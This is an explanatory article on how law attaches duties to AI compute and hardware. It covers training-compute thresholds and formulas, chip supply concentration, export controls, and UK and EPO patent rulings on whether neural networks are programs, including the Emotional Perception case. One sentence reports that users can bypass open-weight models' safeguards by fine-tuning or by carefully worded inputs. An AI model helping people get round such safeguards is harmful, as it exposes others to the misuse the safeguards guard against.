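# Compute and hardware as legal hooks for regulating AI models

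## Models, chips and the idea of a legal hook

A legal hook is a fact to which a legal rule attaches a consequence. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), hardware hooks include a company's possession of a certain chip, or its use of more than a certain amount of computation to build a model. Several bodies of law already use hardware in this way. European patent examiners consider it when deciding whether software can count as an invention. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took a very large amount of computation to build, and United States export law restricts who may receive the most powerful chips. Lawmakers turn to hardware because an AI model is only a file of numbers, which anyone who holds it can copy and which does nothing until a machine runs it. How far rules about hardware can govern models is disputed, and the answer varies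 from rule to rule.

### Models, weights and chips

Most current AI models are artificial neural networks, which are mathematical models built from many layers of simple operations. A network's weights are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. A developer chooses the network's structure and then trains it. In training, a computer runs a piece of data through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the developer repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more specialised data, then shapes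 the model for use. The model consists of the network structure and the final weights, and running it to produce outputs is called inference.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of these operations at once. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws roughly as much electricity as a microwave oven. Developers need thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine, so they house them in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that one such site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, needs $32 billion and enough electricity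 for the population of Seattle.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running one copy of a large model (inference) takes perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands. Popular services run many copies, however, and their total chip use can exceed that of training.

### Who controls what

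A chip designer such as Nvidia designs the chip and so determines what it can do. A manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC, fabricates it. A data centre operator buys and houses the chips, decides who may use them, and can shut a customer out by cutting the network connection or the power. The developer assembles the data, runs the training and holds the resulting weights. Users send the model questions and receive answers, and most have no direct access to the weights or the hardware.

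One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and develops models. In other cases different companies fill them, and the split between operator and developer causes the most legal trouble. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Under these arrangements, a rule for chip owners applies to the cloud provider rather than the company that holds the model.

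A developer can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on hardware they choose, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of these "open-weight" models, users can also bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or carefully wording their inputs.

### The two meanings of "compute"

"Compute" refers both to the machines and to the amount of calculation they perform. The amount of calculation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

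Legal texts use both measures, sometimes side by side. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (an amount) and groups of connected chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (a speed). A group at that threshold would contain about 100,000 H100s and, at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Confusing the two measures can greatly change a rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, as 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill set a total number of operations. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion H100s, several thousand times as many AI chips as the five largest designers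 had shipped by late 2025.

The machines and the amount of calculation are linked by a formula, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out for companies that must estimate their own training compute:

*C = N × H × U × L*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, and *H* is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, from the manufacturer's data sheet. *U* is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and *L* is the length of the run in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

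*U* is the hardest term to determine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that it usually falls between 20 and 60 percent in language model training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *H* also varies, because a chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission tells companies to count every operation equally regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to the 8-bit format can record up to twice the compute for the same hours on the same chips.

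In a worked example in the guidelines, a developer trains a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The European Commission assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and runs at half that speed. Multiplying 370,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed and one half gives roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A second method estimates training compute from the number of weights and training tokens. Running one token through a network takes about two operations per weight, and the backward step that corrects the weights takes about four more, so training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The hardware formula is consistent with that. At 40 percent of peak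 speed, 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs normally last. Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent.

The two methods also depend on different people's knowledge. A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and can supply most of the first formula without learning anything about the model. The developer knows the number of weights and training tokens, and may well regard these figures as trade secrets. This is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators.

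### Legal hooks and their three uses

The idea behind a legal hook is much older than computing. *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913) uses the term "operative facts" for facts that "suffice to change legal relations". For example, if one adult accepts another's offer, and nothing such as fraud interferes, those facts create a contract. Hohfeld argued that lawyers often confuse physical facts with the legal relations that result from them, and he traced part of the confusion to early law. He quoted the historians Pollock and Maitland on ancient German and Roman law, in which people struggled to see how a right could pass from one person to another unless it was "embodied in some corporeal thing". A person who acquired a right of pasture, for instance, did not fully have it until he had turned his animals out onto the land.

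Rules that regulate software through chips, like the pasture rule, tie something intangible to something physical. Hohfeld's warning also applies to them. A company's possession of a chip is a physical fact, but the duty to obtain a licence before shipping it abroad is a legal relation that a government chose to attach to that fact and could have attached to another.

First, a hook can determine a thing's legal status. In European patent law, for example, the presence of ordinary hardware in a patent claim helps determine whether a neural network qualifies as an invention at all. Such a rule does not itself require anyone to do anything, although rights and duties may later follow from the status.

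Hooks can also trigger duties. Under the AI Act, a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model is among the most capable, and its provider must then notify the Commission and assess the risks. The amount of arithmetic is harmless in itself, but lawmakers chose it because heavily trained models tend to be more capable, and some capabilities are dangerous. In Hohfeld's terms, the figure would ordinarily be an evidential fact, one that gives some grounds for inferring another fact without proving it, but the statute makes it an operative one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that technique, since the law often uses such proxies, but they consider training compute a poor proxy. They would prefer a hook attached to the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute. A spending threshold would cover everything the developer does, including work that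 never results in a model, rather than only particular models.

The remaining use is to control who may buy, receive or use the hardware. Export controls on chips are the main example. Such rules can work without mentioning models, but they affect them indirectly, because without enough chips a developer cannot train a large model and a company cannot serve one to millions of people.

### Why lawmakers turn to hardware

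According to Sastry and colleagues, hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by very few firms. Large data centres show up in satellite images and in planning and power permits, which outsiders already use to track them. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, although the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Hardware is excludable because a chip busy with one customer's calculation is unavailable for another's, and whoever possesses the chip can refuse access. Chips can also be counted, and their speed measured.

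Weights have almost none of this. A copy costs next to nothing to make, leaves the original intact and can be sent abroad over the internet. Sastry and colleagues cite the United States government's failure to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as a sign that controls on published ideas tend to work badly.

The concentration of supply is the most striking of the four properties, and it was still in place in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips and that it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the finest patterns onto silicon and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce most of the fast memory that goes into the chips. Nvidia's designs made up about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and more than 66 percent of the computing capacity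 in use. Ownership is also concentrated. According to a separate count from Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government with authority over a handful of these companies can influence most of the world's supply. Huawei is a growing exception. Its chips made up about 6 percent of the total in 2025 and come from a separate manufacturing chain that the company developed after American export controls cut its access to TSMC.

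Locating a data centre does not reveal which models run there, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. For regulators to learn that, the operator would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. It would also have to distinguish AI work from everything else on the same machines.

Suppose a developer rents 16,000 chips for three months, trains a model, saves the weights and lets the lease run out. The operator still has the chips, which the next customer may use for an entirely different model, and the developer has the weights. A restriction on who may use the chips still applies to the operator and its customers, but it does not follow the weights. The amount of compute used to train the model, by contrast, stays the same for every copy, wherever it goes. Whether anyone can enforce a duty based on training compute once the copies have spread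 is a separate issue. For each hardware rule, the question is whether it applies to the model itself or only to the machine and the person who owns or rents it. Published weights are the hardest case. Even Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through hardware, expect that approach to work less well there, because small deployments need so little compute.

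## How running on hardware gives a neural network technical character

In European patent law, whether an applicant can patent software depends partly on whether the application mentions a machine. A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly over what its claims describe. Each claim is a formal sentence listing the invention's features. Examiners and judges apply the law to that sentence, so different wording may lead to a different result.

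The rule comes from Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, the 1973 treaty under which the European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents. Article 52(1) makes patents available for inventions in all fields of technology if they are new, involve an inventive step (are not obvious to a skilled person) and have some industrial application. Article 52(2) lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, aesthetic creations, ways of doing business, presentations of information and "programs for computers". Article 52(3) excludes these things only to the extent that an application relates to them "as such". The UK's Patents Act 1977 contains the same rule in slightly different words, and British courts work directly from the treaty.

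Hardware matters because patent law excludes computer programs only "as such". Almost every program worth patenting runs on a machine that the applicant can mention in the claim. If "as such" means considered apart from any machine, mentioning a computer takes the claim outside the exclusion. If it means that the program is the only new thing the applicant offers, mentioning an ordinary computer makes no difference. British courts and the EPO disagreed about this for about twenty years. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously adopted the EPO's view, the first of these, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (Briggs and Leggatt, 2026), a case about a neural network.

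The history of the treaty does not help much in interpreting the list. Jacob (2006), in *Aerotel Ltd v Telco Holdings Ltd*, found no purpose common to its items, since nothing obvious links the rules of games with computer programs. The drafters negotiated each item separately, added "as such" to all of them, and left the EPO and national judges to work out the detail.

### The contribution test and the hardware test

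*Aerotel*, a Court of Appeal judgment, decided two appeals together. One concerned a system for making prepaid telephone calls from any phone, and the other a computer set up to produce the documents needed to form a company. Jacob adopted a four-step test proposed by the Comptroller General of Patents, who heads the UK patent office. The examiner

1. construes the claim,
2. identifies the actual contribution,
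3. asks whether that contribution falls solely within the excluded subject matter, and
4. checks whether it is actually technical in nature.

By contribution Jacob meant what the inventor has "really added to human knowledge", judged by substance and not by form (paragraph 43).

Under this test, hardware helps only if it is part of what is new. The company-formation system failed, but the telephone system passed because it routed calls through an extra exchange. This made it "a new physical combination of hardware", even though conventional computers could have done the work. Jacob also gave the example of a new piece of music on a hard drive. If the drive is old, the applicant has added only music, and describing every component of the drive in the claim does not help. A claim to the drive with the music on it is allowable if the drive is new and inventive.

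The EPO's boards of appeal had by then moved towards what Jacob called the "any hardware" approach, under which a claim avoids Article 52(2) if it involves physical hardware, "however mundane". Jacob thought that even pencil and paper would do. In an early case about pension benefits, quoted by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the board described a computer system as "a physical entity, man-made for a utilitarian purpose". The apparatus in that case escaped the exclusion but the method of using it did not, whereas in a later case about auctions both escaped. Escaping the exclusion did the applicants little good. Colin Birss, who appeared for the Comptroller in *Aerotel*, described the approach as "The Lord Giveth, the Lord Taketh away", because when the boards came to inventive step they assumed that the skilled person already knew the excluded business idea, which left nothing inventive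 in the claim.

Jacob rejected the approach. A claim to a book containing a new story, or to an iPod loaded with a new song, involves hardware and is new and non-obvious, yet everyone agrees it should fail. He called it "not intellectually honest" to reach that result by pretending the story or the song was already known.

A European Patent Office board replied nineteen days later in *T 0154/04 (Estimating sales activity / DUNS LICENSING ASSOCIATES)* (2006), usually known as *Duns*. The board treated invention, novelty, inventive step and industrial application as four separate requirements. Technical character belongs to the invention requirement and does not depend on what people knew before, so an examiner should not compare the claim with earlier technology when applying Article 52. Jacob's test makes that comparison at its second step. In the board's view, the test rested on the layman's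 idea of an invention as something new and was "not consistent with a good-faith interpretation" of the convention.

*Duns* also shows that, on the EPO's reading, the exclusion still covers methods that can be carried out without technical means. The applicant claimed a method of estimating product sales that used a "database". According to the extract in IPPT's *Methods of business research are excluded "as such" from patentability*, the board observed that any collection of data could be a database, so a person could carry out the whole method without any technical means, and it held that the method was not an invention. An amended version of the method passed Article 52. The applicant's claims to a system failed later, for lack of an inventive step.

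The boards could set such a low threshold because of an earlier European Patent Office decision, *Two identities/COMVIK* (2003), on claims that mix technical and non-technical features. Such a claim can be an invention, but only the features that contribute to its technical character can support an inventive step. The board in *Duns* added that a feature which is non-technical on its own may still count if it interacts with the technical features to solve a technical problem. On this view, Jacob missed the point when he complained of dishonesty, since the boards ignore only the non-technical features that don't help solve a technical problem.

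The European Patent Office's Enlarged Board, which rules on points of law that divide the ordinary boards, endorsed this whole line of cases in *G 0001/19 (Pedestrian simulation)* (2021). The application concerned a computer simulation of how people move through an environment. The questions put to the board were about inventive step, but it also confirmed the hardware test, holding that "a method involving technical means is an invention". A claim passes this test if it mentions a computer or a computer-readable storage medium. The Enlarged Board accepted that this had made Article 52 easier to satisfy and the inventive step requirement harder to meet.

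### Matching music by mood

Emotional Perception AI Ltd wanted to patent a way of recommending music or other media that would give the listener a similar emotional response. Existing services mostly rely on people sorting tracks by genre or on other users' playlists. The company trained a neural network to match tracks using measurable properties of their sound, such as tempo, tone and loudness.

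Training uses pairs of tracks, each with a written description of how people perceive it, such as happy and exciting or sad and relaxing. A separate language-processing network turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates, and the distance between two vectors shows how differently people perceive the two tracks. The network in the claim produces another vector for each track from its physical properties, which gives a second distance. Training adjusts this network's weights to make the second distance match the first more closely, bringing the vectors together if they are too far apart and separating them if they are too close. After many repetitions the company freezes the weights. The network can then produce a vector for a new track from its sound alone, and the system recommends tracks with nearby vectors.

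The main claims cover the neural network only as part of a larger system or method. Claim 1 is for a system consisting of the trained network, a database of files, a communications network, a user's device and the processing that connects them. Claim 4, which the courts concentrated on, is for the corresponding method, from training the network to sending the user a file.

Phil Thorpe, the Hearing Officer who decided the application for the UK patent office in June 2022, accepted that the system was simpler and faster than the closest earlier one but refused the patent. He considered the company's insight, telling the network to train on pairs and align the distances, to be "no more than a computer programming activity". The system affected the world outside the computer by sending someone a song they were likely to enjoy, but he thought that benefit was subjective and cognitive, not technical.

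The High Court reversed the hearing officer's decision. In *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, Mann (2023) asked both sides after the hearing to identify exactly what the computer was and where the program was. The patent office answered that a network built as a dedicated electronic device was a computer, but had no program to which the exclusion could apply. Mann assumed this was because nobody had written the network's instructions, as it had learned for itself how to behave. He held that a network simulated on an ordinary computer was not a program either, because it had learned in the same way (paragraphs 54 to 58). The training software was a program, but the company was not claiming it. Mann added that, even if he was wrong about this, the system produced a technical effect outside the computer, because it chose a file by technical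 criteria and sent it to someone (paragraph 76).

The UK Intellectual Property Office, in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)*, told its examiners not to object to inventions involving neural networks under the exclusion for computer programs. The Court of Appeal removed the basis for that instruction in July 2024, in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited*. Birss (2024) defined a computer as a machine that processes information and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. The weights were therefore a program, even though the network had learned them from data, because a different set of weights would make the same machine process information differently.

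Birss then restored the Hearing Officer's refusal. A file was worth recommending because of how people perceived it, which he called a matter of aesthetics (paragraph 79). Mann had stressed that the network selected files in a technical way, but Birss said this was only because the network was a computer, and the same argument would apply equally to a computerised financial trading system that the courts had already held unpatentable. He added that inventions using neural networks were in "no better and no worse position" than other computer-implemented inventions.

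### The Supreme Court abandons the contribution test

All three rulings applied *Aerotel*, and nobody challenged it until the case reached the Supreme Court. The first of the three issues there was whether to keep it (paragraphs 25 to 67). British courts are not strictly bound by the EPO, but they follow the settled case law of its boards, especially the Enlarged Board's, unless convinced that it is wrong or beyond the range of reasonable disagreement. The Enlarged Board had rejected the *Aerotel* approach as a misreading of the treaty. Briggs and Leggatt therefore did not have to decide which reading was better, and they saw no compelling reason to depart from the Board's view.

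They thought the criticism had merit, though. Article 52(2) is about whether the subject matter of a claim is an invention. An examiner using the *Aerotel* test never asks that question directly, but moves from reading the claim to identifying what the inventor has added to human knowledge. Identifying that contribution already involves novelty and inventive step, which Article 52(1) treats as separate requirements (paragraphs 59 to 63).

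The Comptroller objected that nobody had identified a case that would have come out differently under the EPO's test, so the change would disrupt the patent office without benefit. The justices answered that the office has to apply the law as it stands, and that if outcomes stayed the same, the change would do little harm beyond requiring some retraining (paragraphs 51 and 52). The Comptroller also argued that mixing the EPO's test with the established British method of judging inventive step would create a "Frankenstein monster". The justices avoided this by adopting all the principles from *Duns* except the last, which concerns the EPO's own technique for assessing inventive step. They regarded that technique as office practice, not a treaty requirement (paragraphs 65 to 67).

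The Comptroller's remaining objection was that the hardware test is "window-dressing", since any competent drafter can put a computer into a claim. The Comptroller was surely right about drafting practice, and the justices did not really dispute it. They accepted that the test "imposes only a low hurdle", but replied that this follows from the words "as such" and that the Comptroller had offered no other interpretation of Article 52 (paragraph 60). Jacob's objection is more substantial because he did have another interpretation, which depends on what a program is.

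### What the justices mean by a computer and a program

The second issue was whether a neural network is a program at all (paragraphs 68 to 96). If it were not, the exclusion would never apply and the hardware test would be unnecessary. The company said that a computer must have a central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions one after another, and that a program must be a sequence of logical commands for such a unit. A network built directly into a circuit has neither. Since a simulated network works the same way and gives the same results, the company argued that it could not be a program either.

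Briggs and Leggatt agreed with the company that Birss had defined a computer too broadly. A smoke detector, a basic oven and an old-fashioned jukebox all process information, but nobody calls them computers, because people do not use them to perform computations (paragraph 76). The justices therefore treated a computer as a machine that performs computations, but refused to limit the word to conventional digital machines. Engineers once used electronic analogue computers and are now developing quantum ones, and it would be unreasonable to tie a patent treaty to whichever technology is prevalent (paragraph 77). On this view, a program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow "to produce desired manipulations of data" (paragraph 79).

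The justices then corrected an assumption both sides had made in the lower courts, that a neural network can be a physical machine. CIPA, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys, which intervened in the appeal, had complained that the Court of Appeal mischaracterised networks in this way. Briggs and Leggatt relied on the company's expert, Professor Pardoe, who described a network as a series of mathematical operations. The same network can run on an ordinary computer, on neuromorphic hardware (chips designed to embody a network) or on chips that a user can reconfigure after manufacture. Since the network is the same in each case, it cannot be any type of hardware (paragraphs 80 to 84). It is an abstract model, and the computer is the machine that runs it.

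From there it is a short step to calling the network a program. A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a further number called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 1 and 2, a bias of zero, and a function that outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it is not. With weights of −0.5 and 1, the total is 1.5 and the output is 1. With weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is −1.5 and the output is 0. Changing only the weights has changed what the same machine does with the same inputs. Birss had made this point about weights. Briggs and Leggatt extended it to the number of layers, the connections between neurons and the activation functions, since changing any of these also changes how the machine processes the same data. They concluded that the network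 as a whole is a program (paragraphs 87 and 88). Since an AI model consists of these elements, it is a computer program under European patent law.

The interveners argued that weights are data used by a program, not instructions to the machine. The justices did not discuss this argument at length, but it has some merit. On an ordinary computer, the code that multiplies and adds stays the same whatever the weights are, and although weights affect the output, so do ordinary inputs. The best reply is probably that weights, unlike inputs, stay fixed from one use to the next and determine how the machine processes every input. The justices did not have to separate instructions from data within the network because they treated it as a single set of instructions.

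A set of instructions is still a program even if nobody can change it. Birss had pointed to the chip in a payment card, whose program nobody can alter but is still distinct from the chip. The justices also relied on *Gale's Application*, a 1990s Court of Appeal case, which held that a program remained a program after the applicant had put it permanently into the circuitry of a read-only memory. In the same way, a trained network is a program even if a manufacturer builds its frozen weights into a circuit and makes thousands of identical copies (paragraphs 90 and 91).

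The company's other main argument was that nobody writes the weights or can predict them. Briggs and Leggatt answered that computers routinely generate programs, for example when a compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. They also agreed with an EPO board's reasoning in *Mitsubishi*, a 2022 decision about a neural network, that the training data and procedure fully determine the weights, whether or not a human could have worked them out in advance (paragraphs 93 to 95).

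Even if the company had won on this issue, it would have faced another exclusion. Birss remarked that if the weights were not a program, it was hard to see why they were not a mathematical method, which Article 52(2) also excludes "as such". The hardware test would then have been just as important.

### An abstract network in a technical claim

The third issue was whether the exclusion covered the whole claim. The justices held (paragraphs 97 and 98) that the claimed method uses technical means, since a neural network has to run on computer hardware of some kind. The claims also mention a database, a communications network and a user's device, all of which "require or constitute hardware". The claims therefore have technical character and are not for a program as such.

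The justices can hold that a network is not hardware and still rely on hardware to give the claim technical character, because the two holdings are about different things. The first is about the network, which is one feature of the claim. The second is about the claim as a whole, which covers using that network on a machine to recommend files. The type of machine doesn't affect whether the network is a program or whether the claim is for an invention, though the second question does depend on there being a machine.

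The words "as such" connect the two holdings. Programs are on the list in Article 52(2), so without those words the conclusion that the network is a program would probably have ended the company's case. The words allow a claim to contain a program, and to consist largely of one, as long as something else in it is technical.

The statement that a neural network can run only on hardware is a weaker part of the reasoning. The same is true of practically every useful program, so this ground alone would let almost any software claim through. The statement is also not strictly true, since every step in a neural network is arithmetic and anyone can work out the two-input neuron above with a pencil. The *Duns* board refused a method claim because someone could carry it out without technical means. Emotional Perception's claims avoid that difficulty, since nobody can send a file over a communications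 network to a user's device without equipment. The result is therefore secure, but the hardware named in the claims supports it better than the general statement about neural networks does.

The more serious difficulty comes from *Aerotel* (paragraph 31), where Jacob distinguished two meanings of "program". In the narrow sense, a program is an abstract set of instructions that someone could write on paper, so any machine is additional to the program, and mentioning one takes the claim outside the exclusion. In the wide sense, a program also includes the instructions on a disk or chip that makes a computer carry them out, so an ordinary computer loaded with the program is still only a program as such. Jacob chose the wide meaning because he thought that the drafters "meant to exclude real computer programs", and that the narrow meaning would leave the exclusion "without real content".

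Briggs and Leggatt adopted something close to the narrow meaning by treating the network as both abstract and a program, and they did not answer this argument directly. They cite *Gale* to show that a program remains a program after someone builds it into a circuit, but they do not follow the rest of the case. Jacob read *Gale* as also rejecting the hardware test, whereas a claim to a read-only memory chip would now pass Article 52 because the chip is hardware.

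Their position is still coherent. A chip with a network built into it contains a program and is also a machine, and the law can treat a claim to the chip differently from a claim to the program alone. But they give up most of the exclusion's effect under Article 52. Jacob's reading would preserve that effect, but it would bring questions of novelty into a provision that does not mention them. The Supreme Court's reading seems to fit the wording of the treaty better, while Jacob gives the more plausible account of what the drafters wanted.

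In patent law, a neural network remains a program even when it runs on hardware, and technical character belongs to a claim that combines the network with a machine. A claim to only a list of weights and connections would presumably still fail. The Enlarged Board's reasoning suggests that a claim to the same list on a computer-readable storage medium would pass, although in practice a file of weights is always stored on something. Getting past Article 52 is not enough to get a patent. The Supreme Court sent the application back to the Hearing Officer, who had to set aside any features that add nothing to its technical character and then consider novelty and inventive step.

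## What the hardware test leaves undecided

An applicant who passes the hardware test must still show that the invention is new and not obvious, and an ordinary computer is neither new nor inventive. When a claim combines a computer with a program, the examiner must therefore decide which features may count towards inventiveness. The EPO's boards call this the intermediate step. The UK Supreme Court adopted it in February 2026 but left the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) to work out how to apply it. On 1 October 2026, a UKIPO hearing officer used it to refuse Emotional Perception's application a second time.

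### The intermediate step

According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the purpose of the step is to filter out features that do not contribute to, or interact with, the technical character of the invention as a whole. A non-technical feature can therefore pass the filter, as a mathematical formula does if it makes a car's brakes respond at the right moment. The examiner can presumably ignore a loudspeaker in a claim to a faster way of compressing files, because the loudspeaker, though technical equipment, contributes nothing to the solution.

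The justices gave little further guidance. According to Corcoran (2026), in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, this was because the parties had argued the case under *Aerotel*, and because anything the justices said about the new step would have bound the lower courts before the UKIPO or the specialist patent judges had considered it.

The UKIPO issued its own instructions to examiners on 14 July 2026. Under the UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), an examiner works in three stages:

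1. Apply the hardware test, and object under the list of exclusions only if the claim involves no technical means at all.
2. Identify the technical character of the invention as a whole, break the claim into its features, and decide for each one whether it contributes to that character.
3. Assess whether the invention is new and inventive, counting only the contributing features towards inventiveness.

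A feature contributes if it helps solve a technical problem by technical means, whether or not it would look technical on its own.

For the last stage, the UK still uses the method from *Pozzoli*, a 2007 Court of Appeal case. The examiner identifies the skilled person and the common general knowledge, meaning what that person would ordinarily know. The examiner then works out the claim's inventive concept, lists how it differs from earlier technology, and asks whether those differences would have been obvious. Mondaq's *UKIPO Publishes New Guidance On The Examination Of UK Patent Applications* (2026) describes the filter as an extra exercise within this method. If the only differences from earlier technology make no technical contribution, the examiner must object that there is no inventive step, however original those differences are.

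The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk (2026) identified two questions that the guidance leaves to the courts: what technical character is, and at what point an examiner should assess it relative to earlier technology. The lack of a definition is the more serious gap, because the whole filter depends on the word "technical". The EPO's Enlarged Board also declined to define the word in its 2021 decision on computer simulations, so examiners have to reason from decided cases.

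### Why a better recommendation was not technical

Emotional Perception's application returned to the UKIPO for a hearing on 4 August 2026. The company argued that its training objective, which aligns the measurable properties of files with people's descriptions of them, was itself technical. According to Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception And The Limits Of Technical Character At The UKIPO*, written by observers at the hearing, the office tested this argument with the example of a bank that trains a similar network on applicants' court judgments and past loan applications, to replace the officer who decides whether to lend. The company would have to say whether that training objective was technical too and, if not, why one based on the sound of songs was.

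The company also argued that the trained network improved the internal functioning of the computer. The Supreme Court had made this argument harder to defend by holding that a network is an abstract entity, not a physical machine.

In his decision, BL O/0894/26, the Hearing Officer set out a way of carrying out the intermediate step. An account of it on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) reproduces his four categories:

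| | Contributes to the claim's technical character | Does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical feature** | Counts towards inventiveness | Ignored |
| **Non-technical feature** | Counts towards inventiveness | Ignored |

Only the columns affect the result, which fits the July guidance that a feature's nature in isolation is irrelevant. The rows are mainly a reminder that examiners should not discard a formula or text merely because patent law excludes it on its own.

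The Hearing Officer had to identify the claim's technical character before sorting its features. The company's representative declined to define it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Thriller At The UKIPO* (2026), so the Hearing Officer defined it himself as computer hardware running a program that selects and outputs a "semantically better" file. The remaining question was whether producing such a file is a technical result.

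He consulted dictionaries and the company's own description of the invention, which referred to "human subjective responses", and concluded that "semantic" meant the emotional significance a person gives to a file. A recommended song was therefore better only in a "subjective psychological sense" (paragraph 53), because the listener would find it closer to what they wanted. He also found that the system did not identify the file faster or with less computing power than earlier systems. That finding is hard to reconcile with the UKIPO's 2022 decision, in which Thorpe accepted that the system was simpler and faster than the closest earlier one.

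With the words "semantically better" removed, the technical character became "computer hardware running a program that selects and outputs a file". The Hearing Officer acknowledged that this might seem reductive, but said the key is "what the invention actually achieves in the real world" (quoted in Uzbeck and Bell, 2026, *Emotional Perception*). The comparison then excluded the details of how the company trained the network. What remained was obvious from common general knowledge alone, so he did not need to discuss earlier patents in depth.

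He added that he would have found an inventive step if a semantically better file had been a technical result. The application therefore failed only because he classified that benefit as not technical. The hardware in the claim made no difference, because it was present whether the recommendations were good or bad.

Thorpe and Birss had also found the benefit non-technical, but they concluded from this that the application was for a program as such, whereas the 2026 decision concluded that the invention was obvious. So far, Emotional Perception's case supports the Comptroller's doubt that the new test would change any outcome. The European Patent Office's examining division had also refused the company's parallel European application for lack of an inventive step, and the company abandoned it. The Hearing Officer cited the refusal as reassurance but noted that such decisions do not bind the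 UKIPO.

One reader who commented on Corcoran's post suggested a type of case that might be decided differently under the new approach. In 2007 the High Court considered a patent application by the Oneida Indian Nation for a gaming system that needed fewer processing steps and data transmissions for each bet. The judge accepted that these advantages could be called technical, but disregarded them because they resulted from implementing a business method. Under the new approach, the features behind them might pass the filter, and the judge would then have to decide whether they were obvious.

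### A gauge that helps the sailor

Two months before the October refusal, another hearing officer, Nikki Dowell, had applied the intermediate step and reached a very different result. FLIR Belgium, which makes marine sensors, wanted a patent on a gauge displayed on a boat's navigation screen. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a New Course for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) gives the example of a gauge for wind angle. A conventional dial shows all 360 degrees, although the sailor needs only the few degrees around the current reading. FLIR's gauge shows the relevant segment and moves to another when the reading crosses a threshold. A built-in delay, called hysteresis, stops the display from flickering when the reading hovers near a segment's edge.

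The examiner had treated nearly all of this as presentation of information, which is on the list of exclusions, leaving only a computer that updates navigation information from sensor data. Dowell restored most of what the examiner had removed. She counted the choice of segment because it depended on live sensor readings, which linked the display to the physical world, and the delay because a flickering display distracts the person steering. She relied on an EPO decision about a device that suppressed advertisements near road junctions, in which the board had accepted that less distraction means safer driving.

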